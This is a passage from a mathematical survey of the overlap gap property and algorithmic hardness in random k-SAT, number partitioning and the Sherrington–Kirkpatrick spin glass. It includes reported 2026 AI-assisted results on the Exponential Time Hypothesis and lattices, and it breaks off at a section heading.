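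Mézard, Mora and Zecchina in 2005, and Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi in 2006, proved part of this picture. For every k ≥ 8, there is a range of densities below the satisfiability threshold in which all but an exponentially small fraction of the solutions are clustered. In *On the Solution-Space Geometry of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi also proved that most variables in each cluster are frozen, meaning that they take the same value in every solution in the cluster. They offered this as an intuitive explanation of why known algorithms fail.

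In 2008 Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan showed that solutions form clusters with frozen variables from a density of about 2^k (log k)/k. A year later the algorithm Fix reached the same density but no higher. The analysis of Fix suggests why the two densities coincide. At density c 2^k (log k)/k, flipping one variable in a typical solution violates about c log k clauses, and repairing each one takes another flip. If c is above 1, most of these clauses contain no variable that can be flipped without violating others, so the repairs violate more clauses. The changes spread until they involve a number of variables proportional to n, and a search that changes a few variables at a time would then be stuck.

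None of this proves that algorithms must fail, because an algorithm might find an exceptional solution that the theorems don't cover. Clustering may also be harmless without frozen variables. *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (2012) notes that some problems present little difficulty until most clusters have frozen variables. Gamarnik describes the connection between clustering and hardness at this stage as purely hypothetical.

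Proofs that particular algorithms fail are also weak evidence that the problem is hard. For example, backtracking algorithms of the kind used in many practical solvers take exponential time at densities above a constant times 2^k/k, but Fix solves formulas well beyond that density in polynomial time.

### Excluding pairs and larger groups of solutions

The OGP covers all solutions, including the exceptional ones. Consider two assignments that differ in xn variables. They violate the same clause only if its literals are false under both, so they must agree on all k of its variables. The probability that at least one of them violates a given clause is therefore 2^(−k)·(2 − (1 − x)^k), and the expected number of pairs of solutions at this distance is about

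exp[n · (log 2 + h(x) − (α/2^k) · (2 − (1 − x)^k))],

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) accounts for the choice of the differing variables. For large k, take x small but much larger than 1/k. Then h(x) and (1 − x)^k are both close to zero, and the exponent is about n(log 2 − 2α/2^k). It is negative once α exceeds (1/2)·2^k log 2. The ordinary OGP for pairs therefore starts at half the satisfiability threshold, far above the density that Fix reaches. Convergence to this formula is slow. At k = 10 the full expression excludes some distance only from a density of about 630, not 355.

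The same calculation for m solutions (m now counts solutions, not clauses) at equal pairwise distances gives log 2 − mα/2^k in place of log 2 − 2α/2^k. The symmetric m-OGP, which forbids such groups of nearly equidistant solutions at some distance, therefore holds above

(2^k log 2)/m.

This kind of count shows only that the groups are absent above the threshold. Below it, their expected number is large, but a few exceptional formulas could account for this average, so the apparent benefit of a larger m might be an artefact of the method. Kızıldağ's *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* rules this out for clause lengths k that grow at least in proportion to log n. Below (2^k log 2)/m, groups of m nearly equidistant solutions exist at every distance. For constant k, the paper proves the corresponding statement only for assignments that may violate a small fraction of the clauses,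 of order e^(−ck) for a constant c > 0.

For any fixed m, the sharp threshold for the symmetric pattern stays at a fraction 1/m of the satisfiability threshold, while Fix reaches only a fraction of about log k/(k log 2), which tends to zero as k grows. The symmetric pattern therefore cannot match Fix for large k unless m grows to at least about k log 2/log k, which is about 15 solutions at k = 100.

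Letting m grow with k creates another difficulty. A new solution must be at a distance of about (log k)/k times n from the others to violate mostly clauses that none of them violates. There are roughly exp[n(log k)²/k] ways to choose it at that distance, and the clauses rule out all of these choices only if α is at least about 2^k (log k)²/k. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, report that Gamarnik and Sudan obtained a bound of this form for a close variant of the problem, in which each clause must contain both a true and a false literal. This bound exceeds the conjectured limit by a factor of log k.

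### Bresler and Huang's theorem

Bresler and Huang removed this factor with a less symmetric pattern. As in Wein's proof for independent sets, they add solutions one at a time and require each to differ from the earlier ones by an intermediate amount, rather than prescribing the distance between every two solutions. They measure this amount by conditional entropy. To define it, they group the variables by the values the earlier solutions give them and record the share of each group that the new solution sets to true. If the number of assignments with these shares grows like e^(sn), the new solution has conditional entropy s. The pattern requires s to be close to β(log k)/k for a suitable constant β.

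At density κ·2^k (log k)/k, each additional solution multiplies the expected number of patterns by at most about

exp[n · ((log k)/k) · (β − κ(1 − βe^(−(β−1))))].

The term β counts the choices for the new solution. The term with κ comes from the clauses that the new solution would violate but no earlier one does. The total is negative when κ exceeds β/(1 − βe^(−(β−1))). This threshold is smallest at β ≈ 3.513, where it equals κ* ≈ 4.911. The first solution contributes at most log 2, so a pattern with on the order of k/log k solutions is exponentially unlikely. But when we interpolate between formulas, a stable algorithm must produce this pattern.

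Bresler and Huang prove that for any κ above 4.911 and large enough k, polynomials of degree D up to order n/log n cannot find solutions with a failure probability below e^(−CD log n), for some constant C. This holds even if the output may be wrong on a fraction of order 1/k of the variables and the corrected assignment may still violate a fraction 1/(k²2^k) of the clauses. The result also covers message-passing methods with a bounded number of rounds. For local algorithms, they prove a stronger result: the probability of success is at most exp(−n^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

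Bresler and Huang also show that polynomials of constant degree can imitate the first phase of Fix. At clause densities below 2^k (log k)/k, these polynomials produce assignments that differ from a solution in at most a fraction k^(−12) of the variables. The limit for low-degree polynomials therefore lies between 1 and 4.911 times 2^k (log k)/k. Bresler and Huang conjecture that the constant is 1, but their method cannot lower the upper bound below about 1.716 without a new idea.

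The table shows these densities as a percentage of 2^k log 2, again to leading order.

| Density | What changes there | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^k (log k)/k | Fix stops, clustering starts | 33% | 6.6% |
| (1/2)·2^k log 2 | OGP for pairs starts | 50% | 50% |
| 4.911·2^k (log k)/k | Bresler and Huang's bound starts | 163% | 33% |
| 2^k log 2 | solutions cease to exist | 100% | 100% |

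At k = 10, Bresler and Huang's formula gives a density above the satisfiability threshold, where there are no solutions to find. The density it gives is below that threshold only from k = 22, and below the density given by the formula for pairs only from k = 58. The theorem therefore concerns long clauses and does not apply directly to random 3-SAT.

*Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) removed a further weakness, the condition on the failure probability. Huang and Sellke use correlation inequalities, instead of adding up the failure probabilities along the path of instances, to show that an algorithm succeeds and remains stable on all K instances with probability at least about q^K, where q depends on its success on a single instance. This gives a contradiction if q^K is larger than the probability of the forbidden pattern. In random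 k-SAT, polynomials of any degree that grows more slowly than n therefore succeed with probability tending to zero. The same holds for large independent sets in sparse random graphs, which rules out a polynomial of such degree that works on 90% of graphs.

### From polynomial degree to running time

These theorems limit polynomials, but in practice we want to know how long a computer needs. Researchers often connect the two by the rule of thumb that polynomials of degree D are about as powerful as algorithms with running time e^(Õ(D)), where the tilde hides powers of a logarithm. A polynomial of degree D in N variables has at most about N^D terms, so a computer can evaluate it term by term in time of about e^(D log N). The converse, that an algorithm with this running time can do no better than such polynomials, is a conjecture based on many examples. Huang and Sellke note that it is false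 in general, even under favourable conditions.

For random k-SAT, where all degrees below order n fail, the rule predicts nearly exponential running time. Huang and Sellke also propose a version based directly on the OGP. If the forbidden pattern appears with probability p, algorithms may need time p^(−c) for some constant c > 0. In random k-SAT p is exponentially small in n, so this version predicts a time of 2^(cn), with no allowance for logarithmic factors. They mention random XOR-SAT, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly, as an exception.

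### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A running time of 2^(cn) also appeared in the theory of worst-case formulas. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. As Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm counts the solutions of any k-SAT formula, for every fixed k, in time

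(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) has five solutions, but its clauses share x₂, so one cannot count solutions for each clause separately. They replace x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. They then write each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, multiply the polynomials, and add up the products over all assignments. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x₃, so the formula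 splits into independent parts and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope −2 determine the line, which gives the original count of 5 at T = 0. The general algorithm uses curves of higher degree and values of T at which a large formula almost splits into smaller parts. OpenAI proves its best bound by a related method that combines tables of numbers along a network.

An algorithm that counts solutions can also find one. We set x₁ to true and count the solutions that remain. If there are none, we set x₁ to false instead. Repeating this for each variable takes n counts.

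### What remains of the predicted hardness

The new algorithm works on every k-SAT formula, including random ones at any fixed density. It runs in time 2^(εn), where ε is of order log log n/√log n and so tends to zero. The claim that random k-SAT needs time 2^(cn) is therefore false for every fixed k, even at densities where the OGP holds. The prediction of time p^(−c) is also false, because p is exponentially small in n.

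The theorems about stable and low-degree algorithms remain true because their proofs do not assume the ETH. They also imply that, for large k, polynomials of degree below order n cannot reproduce the new algorithm's solutions above Bresler and Huang's density. The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time. For large k, no polynomial-time algorithm has been proved to work at densities that exceed the density of Fix by a fixed factor above 1.

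The rule about degree survives only if it allows for logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the failure of every degree below order n would mean that no algorithm runs in time 2^(o(n)), which is now false. The looser rule predicts only a running time of at least exp(n/(log n)^C) for some constant C. Writing out a polynomial of degree D already adds a factor of log n to the exponent, so C = 1 is a natural choice. The new algorithm saves only a factor of about √log n/log log n, which is less than log n, so it doesn't contradict the looser rule. An algorithm with running time 2^(n^0.99) would, because n^0.01 eventually exceeds every power of log n.

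Complexity theorists have adopted a similar fallback for worst-case formulas. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis by Stearns and Hunt, and prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time O(2^(n^(1−ε))) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power of n, so they leave this hypothesis intact, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes. More precise hypotheses are at greater risk. Brunner and colleagues discuss a family of hypotheses that rule out running time 2^(L/(log L)^c) for formulas of length L. The new algorithms refute those with c below 1/2 and leave those with larger c open. Even if the Stearns and Hunt hypothesis is true, random formulas may not be hard, since the slow cases could be rare.

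None of this makes a formula of realistic size easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For random 3-SAT at the satisfiability threshold, Dias and Lima found that the proof guarantees no improvement over trying all 2ⁿ assignments unless log₂ n exceeds 5 × 10¹¹.

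The asymptotic improvement does extend to the largest independent set in a sparse random graph. A circuit with O(n) gates can count the chosen vertices and compare the total with a target. For fixed average degree d, one can therefore write the problem as a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables and solve it in time 2^(o(n)). Fortnow points out, however, that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target, because the translation into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take about 2^(n/2) time.

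## Splitting numbers into two nearly equal sums

Number partitioning is the special case of Subset Sum in which the target is half the total. Given n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the task is to divide them into two groups whose sums are as nearly equal as possible. This means choosing signs x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1, to minimise the discrepancy

|a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ|.

In the general notation, R is the list of numbers and H(x, R) is minus the discrepancy. This problem arises in dividing jobs between two processors and in forming medical treatment and control groups with similar characteristics. In the random version, each number is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution.

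Number partitioning is NP-hard, but *The Easiest Hard Problem* points out that this hardness depends on exponentially precise numbers. If the numbers are short integers, a computer can tabulate every possible subset sum.

### The best partition and the differencing method

Counting sign choices indicates the size of the smallest discrepancy. For a fixed choice of signs, the signed sum is normal with variance n, so it lies within √n·2^(−E) of zero with probability about 0.8·2^(−E). There are 2ⁿ choices of signs, so on average about 0.8·2^(n−E) of them come this close, and this average falls below 1 near E = n. In 1986 Karmarkar, Karp, Lueker and Odlyzko proved that the smallest discrepancy is of order √n·2^(−n). The exponent E conveniently measures a solution's quality, and OPT corresponds to E = n.

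Karmarkar and Karp's differencing method repeatedly puts the two largest numbers on opposite sides, without yet deciding which goes where, and replaces them with their difference. From 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the first step replaces 8 and 7 with 1 and leaves 6, 5, 4 and 1. The next steps leave 4, 1, 1, then 3, 1, and finally 2. Undoing the steps gives the groups {8, 6} and {7, 5, 4}, with sums 14 and 16. The best partition is {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}, which both sum to 15, but the first step rules it out by separating 8 from 7.

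Neighbouring numbers in a sorted list of n differ by about 1/n, so n/2 differencing steps leave about n/2 numbers of size 1/n. The next round makes them smaller by a factor of about n/2, the one after by n/4, and so on for log₂ n rounds. The product of these factors is about 2^((log₂ n)²/2), so by this rough calculation the method reaches E ≈ (log₂ n)²/2 on long lists.

This calculation assumes that the numbers remain evenly spread after each round. They do not in a variant that pairs off the whole list in each round, and Lueker proved that this variant's discrepancy shrinks only to order 1/n. Yakir proved in 1996 that the version that always takes the two largest numbers has expected discrepancy 2^(−Θ(log² n)) when the numbers are uniform on [0, 1]. The constant 1/2 comes from a non-rigorous calculation by Boettcher and Mertens, cited in *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning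 Problem* (Gamarnik and Kızıldağ, 2021).

With that constant, differencing leaves a discrepancy of about 2^(−22), or 2 × 10⁻⁷, for n = 100. The best partition has a discrepancy of about 10 · 2^(−100), or 8 × 10⁻³⁰, which is about 3 × 10²² times smaller. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) reports that differencing was still the best known polynomial-time method more than forty years after its invention.

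Improving a partition one move at a time hardly helps. Moving aᵢ to the other group changes the signed sum by 2|aᵢ|, and even the smallest |aᵢ| is typically of order 1/n. A partition with a discrepancy much smaller than 1/n is therefore almost always a local optimum, which no single move improves. Researchers have tried without success to refine the output of differencing with simulated annealing and similar local searches.

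### Overlap gaps for pairs and for larger groups

Gamarnik and Kızıldağ looked for an overlap gap among partitions with exponent E = εn. The expected number of pairs of such partitions that differ in δn positions is about

2^(n(1 + h(δ) − 2ε)),

where h is the entropy function from the satisfiability count, now with logarithms to base 2. If ε is above 1/2, the exponent is negative for small δ. At ε = 0.75 it is negative for δ below 0.11, so two different partitions of this quality differ in at least 11% of their positions. (They also agree in at least 11%, unless they are exact opposites, because flipping every sign leaves the discrepancy unchanged.)

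This gap slows down a Markov chain that flips one sign at a time and has the Gibbs measure as its equilibrium. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ prove that, at exponentially low temperatures, a chain started at the best partition, or one flip away from it, needs exponential time to leave that neighbourhood, even though about half or more of the Gibbs measure lies elsewhere. The chain therefore samples badly from this starting point, but the theorem does not cover a search that starts from a random partition.

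For ε below 1/2, counting pairs does not rule out any distance between two good partitions. A different count still works if both partitions belong to the same instance. If they differ in k positions, half the difference between their signed sums is the signed sum of those k numbers alone, which must therefore also be close to zero. There are only C(n, k)·2^k such sums, so for any fixed ε > 0 none is close enough to zero when k is below a certain fraction of n. So good partitions are isolated from one another at every such ε. The argument against stable algorithms, however, involves solutions of different instances. Their signed sums contain different numbers, which do not cancel, so this second count does not apply.

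For m solutions at nearly equal distances δn, the expected number of groups is about

2^(n(1 + (m − 1)h(δ) − mε)).

The first term counts the choices for the first solution, the second counts the choices for the others near it, and the last comes from the m conditions on the signed sums. For small enough δ, the exponent is negative once m exceeds 1/ε. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ take m to be about 2/ε, which gives an m-OGP for every fixed ε > 0, even when the solutions belong to different correlated instances. At ε = 0.1, for example, there is no set of 20 solutions in which every pair differs in about 0.5% of positions.

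### Why the number of solutions has to grow

An exponent of εn is still far above the (log₂ n)²/2 that differencing reaches. When E is a vanishing fraction of n, no fixed m gives an overlap gap. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ prove that in this case, for every fixed m and every value between 0 and 1, there are m solutions whose pairwise overlaps are all close to that value.

The first solution contributes a factor of 2ⁿ to the count, while each condition on a signed sum contributes a factor of only 2^(−E). Cancelling the 2ⁿ therefore takes at least n/E solutions, and this number grows with n if E is much smaller than n. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ use m = 2n/E to prove an m-OGP for every E that grows faster than √(n log₂ n).

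If the solutions differ in d positions, each further solution can be chosen in about 2^(d log₂(n/d)) ways, so d log₂(n/d) must stay below about E. The distances between solutions must also be equal to within about d/m. Otherwise some of the signed sums may almost determine others, and the m conditions no longer contribute a full factor of 2^(−E) each. Since distances are whole numbers, this tolerance must be at least about 1, so d must be at least about m, which is about n/E. Both bounds on d can hold only if E² is at least of order n log₂ n. This informal argument concerns the counting method, and Gamarnik and Kızıldağ leave open whether the gap itself disappears at smaller exponents.

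If n is a billion and the unknown constants are set to 1, √(n log₂ n) is about 173,000, whereas differencing reaches an exponent of about 450. The OGP therefore covers most of the range between the best partition and the one differencing finds, but it does not explain the part between these two exponents.

### Which stable algorithms the gap excludes

The theorem about algorithms covers a much narrower range of E than the OGP does, since it requires E to be larger than about n/(log n)^(1/5). An algorithm counts as stable here if a small change in the numbers alters its output in at most n/(log n)^C positions, for a suitable constant C, plus a constant times the squared size of the change. The algorithm may run for any length of time, but its failure probability must be very small.

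The limit comes from the way the proof produces m solutions at equal distances. The proof runs the algorithm on many independent instances and on gradual interpolations between each of them and a common starting instance. At some step, the outputs for two of the instances must pass through the forbidden distance, and the proof labels the pair with that step. By Ramsey's theorem, any large enough collection with labelled pairs contains m members whose pairs all have the same label. The outputs for these m instances form the forbidden pattern. But the required number of instances is doubly exponential in the product of m and the number of steps, and the proof only works with fewer than 2ⁿ instances. Since m and the number of steps both grow as E/n shrinks, the argument soon breaks down. The factor (log₂ n)^(1/5) is only about 2 when n is a billion, so the proven range barely extends beyond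 exponents proportional to n.

It is also unclear whether differencing is stable. In simulations with n = 50, 100 and 500, Gamarnik and Kızıldağ ran it on pairs of correlated instances. The two partitions were nearly identical when the numbers changed by less than the discrepancy that differencing reaches, which is about 2^(−22) for n = 100. Larger changes altered a number of positions proportional to n. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ take the gradual dependence on the size of the change as a sign of stability, but could not prove that differencing is stable. Any such stability would be weak, since changes in the seventh decimal place already affect the partition.

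### A gap around one solution at a time

In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem*, Mallarapu and Sellke (2025) used this sensitivity to prove hardness almost down to the level of differencing. Their proof concerns algorithms of low coordinate degree. A function has coordinate degree D if it is a sum of functions that each depend arbitrarily on at most D of the n numbers. This class is much larger than the class of polynomials of degree D.

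The proof fixes one solution x of an instance and redraws a few of the n numbers, about log(n/D) on average. This changes the output of an algorithm of coordinate degree D in at most about D log(n/D) positions on average. Up to constants, there are at most 2^(E/4) partitions within E/log(n/E) positions of x. Each solves the new instance with probability about 2^(−E), because at least one number in its signed sum is new. So the new instance almost certainly has no solution near x. If the algorithm succeeds on one instance with probability p, it succeeds on both with probability at least p². When D is well below E/log²(n/E), its two outputs are also likely to be close together. Two solutions are almost never that close, so p must tend to zero.

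Because x is fixed before the numbers change, the count does not include the factor 2ⁿ for choosing the first solution. Mallarapu and Sellke call this a conditional overlap gap property. It excludes only solutions near the one the algorithm has found, rather than all close pairs at once, so it needs no groups of m solutions. The result holds for every E that grows faster than log² n. It also covers algorithms that compute real numbers and round them randomly to signs. Since good partitions are isolated, the rounding either affects only a few positions or is too random to produce a good partition.

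Under the rule of thumb that links degree to running time, reaching exponent E should take about 2^E time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A simple method achieves this. It sets aside E of the numbers, balances the rest to within about 1, and tries all 2^E sign patterns on the E numbers set aside. For n = 100 and E = 30, about a billion trials reduce the discrepancy to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹, about forty times smaller than differencing alone achieves.

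Mallarapu and Sellke nevertheless question whether the rule applies here, because in earlier uses the objective changed little when the input changed. The rule clearly fails for ordinary polynomials. Mallarapu and Sellke's theorem implies that even polynomials of degree n^(c log n), for a small constant c, cannot match differencing, which runs in polynomial time.

### Hardness from lattices

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan used a different argument, which covers every polynomial-time algorithm. They proved that an algorithm that partitions random numbers much better than differencing would also solve a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d independent vectors in d-dimensional space. It has many bases, and finding short vectors seems hard when given a basis of long ones. Their proof links worst-case instances to random ones, a kind of link that Gamarnik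 had called ideal.

The reduction turns an arbitrary lattice into random numbers:

1. It draws n random vectors, spread widely enough that their positions within the cells of the lattice are almost uniform, whatever the lattice. Each position consists of d coordinates between 0 and 1.
2. It rounds the d coordinates to fractions with different prime denominators. By the Chinese remainder theorem, it can then pack them into a single fraction without losing information. With a little added noise, this gives n random numbers.
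3. It passes these numbers to the partitioning algorithm. If the signed sum is close enough to zero, the same signs applied to the original vectors give a point very close to the lattice. A small correction turns it into a lattice vector shorter than the longest vectors the reduction started with.

Repeating this yields shorter and shorter vectors. The partitioning algorithm need only succeed with probability 1/n^C for some constant C, because the reduction can check each answer and rerun the algorithm if it fails.

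To exploit an algorithm with exponent (log n)^(2+c), the reduction sets n to about 2^(10·d^(1/(1+c))), much larger than the dimension d, so polynomial time in n is subexponential time in d. The best known lattice algorithms find vectors within a factor of about 2^(√d) of the shortest possible in time of about 2^(√d), ignoring logarithmic factors in both exponents. For c above 1, the reduction would achieve a smaller factor in less time. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan assume that no algorithm can do this for all lattices. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches discrepancy 2^(−(log n)^(3+c)) for any c > 0. Whether differencing can be improved from (log n)² to (log n)³ in the exponent remains open. The same paper proves a similar result for the symmetric binary perceptron.

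Anthropic published four papers on lattices in November 2026, which gave researchers reason to recheck the assumption. One describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, a special family. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems without that structure. The attack does not appear to affect Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's assumption, which concerns ordinary computers and requires only that lattice problems are hard on some lattices. This is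 an inference, because CIRG discusses encryption systems, not the much looser approximations in the assumption.

### Geometric bounds and reductions compared

The table compares the results, again for n equal to a billion and with unknown constants set to 1. Differencing reaches an exponent of about 450.

| Result | Holds for exponents above about | n = 10⁹ | Algorithms excluded | Unproved assumption |
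|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamarnik and Kızıldağ | n/(log₂ n)^(1/5) | 500 million | stable | none |
| Mallarapu and Sellke | (log₂ n)² | 900 | low coordinate degree | none |
| Vafa and Vaikuntanathan | (log₂ n)³ | 27,000 | all polynomial-time | hardness of lattice problems |

The two geometric bounds do not depend on the lattice assumption, but an algorithm outside the classes they cover could still succeed, as lattice methods do on some other problems that have an overlap gap. The reduction applies to all classes of algorithm, but its conclusion would no longer follow if someone found a faster lattice algorithm. New, faster satisfiability algorithms have already refuted the ETH, but they save far too little time to threaten the lattice assumption.

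If the lattice assumption is correct, number partitioning remains hard at exponents far below √(n log₂ n), where nobody has established an m-OGP, and at many exponents where Gamarnik and Kızıldağ proved that there is no m-OGP for any fixed m. The absence of this kind of gap is therefore not evidence that a problem is easy.

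## The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, where near-optimal solutions can be found

Cliques, long satisfiability formulas and number partitioning all have much better solutions than any known fast algorithm finds. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has a similarly rugged objective, but a fast algorithm gets as close to its optimum as one likes. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the model in 1975 as a simplified spin glass. It has n spins x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1, and every pair of spins has a coupling g_ij drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The objective is

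H(x, R) = (1/√n) · Σ_{i<j} g_ij x_i x_j,

where R is the table of couplings. A positive coupling favours equal signs and a negative one favours opposite signs. These preferences conflict. If spins 1 and 2 should agree, and 2 and 3 should agree, but 1 and 3 should differ, at least one pair has to lose. For n = 1000, satisfying every coupling would give a value of about 12,600, but the best configuration reaches only about 760. Weighted by strength, it satisfies just 53% of the couplings. A random configuration typically has a value of about 22, positive or negative.

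For arbitrary couplings, the problem is NP-hard and hard to approximate. With random couplings, a simple method is to compute the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix and take the signs of its entries, which gives a value of about 0.637n, or 83% of the optimum.

### Parisi's formula for the optimum

Counting configurations gives an upper bound on the optimum, but the bound is not tight. The value of a fixed configuration is normal with variance about n/2, so the expected number of configurations with a value above en is about exp[n(log 2 − e²)]. This drops below 1 at e ≈ 0.833, which gives a bound of about 0.833n, while OPT is about 0.763n. The gap arises because similar configurations have similar values, so very good ones tend to occur together in a few exceptional instances, which raise the expected number.

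The physicist Giorgio Parisi found the exact value around 1980 by a non-rigorous method. His formula minimises over functions γ on the interval from 0 to 1 that are non-negative, never decrease and have a finite integral. For each γ, one solves the equation

∂Φ/∂t + ½ ∂²Φ/∂y² + ½ γ(t) (∂Φ/∂y)² = 0

backwards in t, starting from Φ(1, y) = |y|. The formula is then

OPT/n → min over γ of [Φ(0, 0) − ½ ∫₀¹ t γ(t) dt].

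The variable y is the field that the other spins exert on a single spin, and the spin contributes |y| when it aligns with that field. If γ is zero everywhere, the equation becomes the heat equation, and Φ(0, 0) is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The best constant function, γ ≈ 0.81, gives 0.769. The minimum over all permitted functions is about 0.7632.

Francesco Guerra proved that every choice of γ gives an upper bound on the optimum, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that the smallest of these bounds is exact. Gamarnik remarks that the formula is worthy of two major prizes, the Nobel Prize that Parisi won in 2021 and the Abel Prize that Talagrand won in 2024.

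### Samples arranged in a tree

A similar formula holds at any inverse temperature β, with log(2 cosh y) in place of |y|. The minimum is over probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, and the unique minimiser is called the Parisi measure. Physicists interpret it as the distribution of the absolute value of the overlap between two independent samples from the Gibbs measure. The overlap's sign carries no information because reversing all the spins leaves H unchanged. As β grows, β times the cumulative distribution function of the Parisi measure converges to the optimal γ.

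For β up to 1, the Parisi measure puts all its weight on 0, so two samples are almost orthogonal. Above β = 1, the overlap varies from one pair of samples to the next, and the samples are ultrametric, meaning that among any three samples, the two smallest overlaps are equal. For example, if x and y have overlap 0.8 and z has overlap 0.3 with x, then z also has overlap 0.3 with y.

One can therefore draw the samples as the leaves of a tree in which the overlap of two samples is the height of their last common branch point. Dmitry Panchenko proved ultrametricity under a technical condition that holds after a negligible random perturbation of the objective. The tree branches at the heights in the support of the Parisi measure, which is the set of overlaps that occur.

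This gives the first of the three meanings of continuity. If the support has no gap, the tree branches at every height from 0 up to some largest overlap q_β. If it has a gap, such as one between 0.3 and 0.7, branches that separate at 0.3 do not divide again until 0.7.

Physicists had long believed that this model has no gap, but until 2026 mathematicians had to assume it. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that for every β above 1 the support is the whole interval from 0 to q_β. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026) contains another proof. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended the result to zero temperature, where the support includes every overlap from 0 up to, but not including, 1. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote Chen's proof, and the main theorems were checked by computer in Lean,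 assuming seven analytic inputs.

The measure has a smooth density below q_β and a positive probability at q_β. Chen shows that 1 − q_β lies between 1/β² and 2/β², so at β = 10 the largest overlap is between 0.98 and 0.99. Lopatto proves that two samples have this largest overlap with probability above 41%. Physicists estimate numerically that this probability is about 45% for very large β.

The result at zero temperature also rules out the OGP at every fixed level below the optimum. For every u from 0 up to 1 and every margin η > 0, a large instance has, with high probability, two configurations within ηn of the optimum whose overlap is arbitrarily close to u. Inferring the OGP from a gap in the Parisi measure is less direct, because such a gap concerns only typical pairs.

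### Subag's path from the centre to the sphere

A continuously branching tree suggests searching for a good solution by starting at the root and taking small steps towards the leaves. *Following the ground-states of full-RSB spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm for spherical spin glasses, where x can be any vector of length √n. The objective may also include interactions among three or more spins. A function ν summarises the strengths of the interactions, so that the objective values at two points with overlap q have covariance nν(q). With only the couplings of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, ν(q) = q²/2.

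The algorithm starts at the centre of the sphere, which has radius √n, and takes k steps of length √(n/k), each orthogonal to its current position. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds n/k to the squared distance from the centre, so the last step ends on the sphere.

To choose a direction, the algorithm looks at the curvature of H in the directions orthogonal to its position. At squared length qn, the largest eigenvalues of the curvature matrix are close to 2√ν″(q). A step along one of their eigenvectors raises H by half the eigenvalue times the squared step length, which is √ν″(q)·n/k. The slope of H in that direction does no harm, because the algorithm can step either way along the eigenvector and chooses the way in which H does not slope downwards. With many small steps, the total is close to

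n ∫₀¹ √ν″(q) dq.

For ν(q) = q²/2 this equals n, which is also the maximum on the sphere, since the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is about 2. Subag proves that suitable directions exist simultaneously at every point inside the sphere, so the algorithm's earlier choices cannot leave it stuck.

Subag needs the support of the Parisi measure to have no gap only to show that no better solutions exist. Suppose the support contains a small interval starting at q. Then from some near-optimal point at squared length qn, the tree branches in many mutually orthogonal directions, towards near-optimal points slightly further out. The slope of H can be large in only a few of these directions. In the others, the improvement has to come from the curvature, so H can't improve faster than it does under the algorithm. If there is no gap anywhere, the best value on the sphere therefore grows at exactly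 the algorithm's rate as the sphere expands. Across a gap there are no such nearby branches, and the best points on a larger sphere may be much better than any that small steps can reach.

If the algorithm follows several orthogonal directions at each step, it builds a tree. When the support has no gap, the leaves of this tree are near-optimal and their overlaps cover the range from 0 to 1. Louigi Addario-Berry and Pascal Maillard studied algorithms that descend an idealised tree of this kind and look only a limited distance ahead. *Algorithmic Thresholds in Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2020) reports that these algorithms find a near-optimum efficiently if and only if there is no gap.

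### Montanari's path to a corner of the cube

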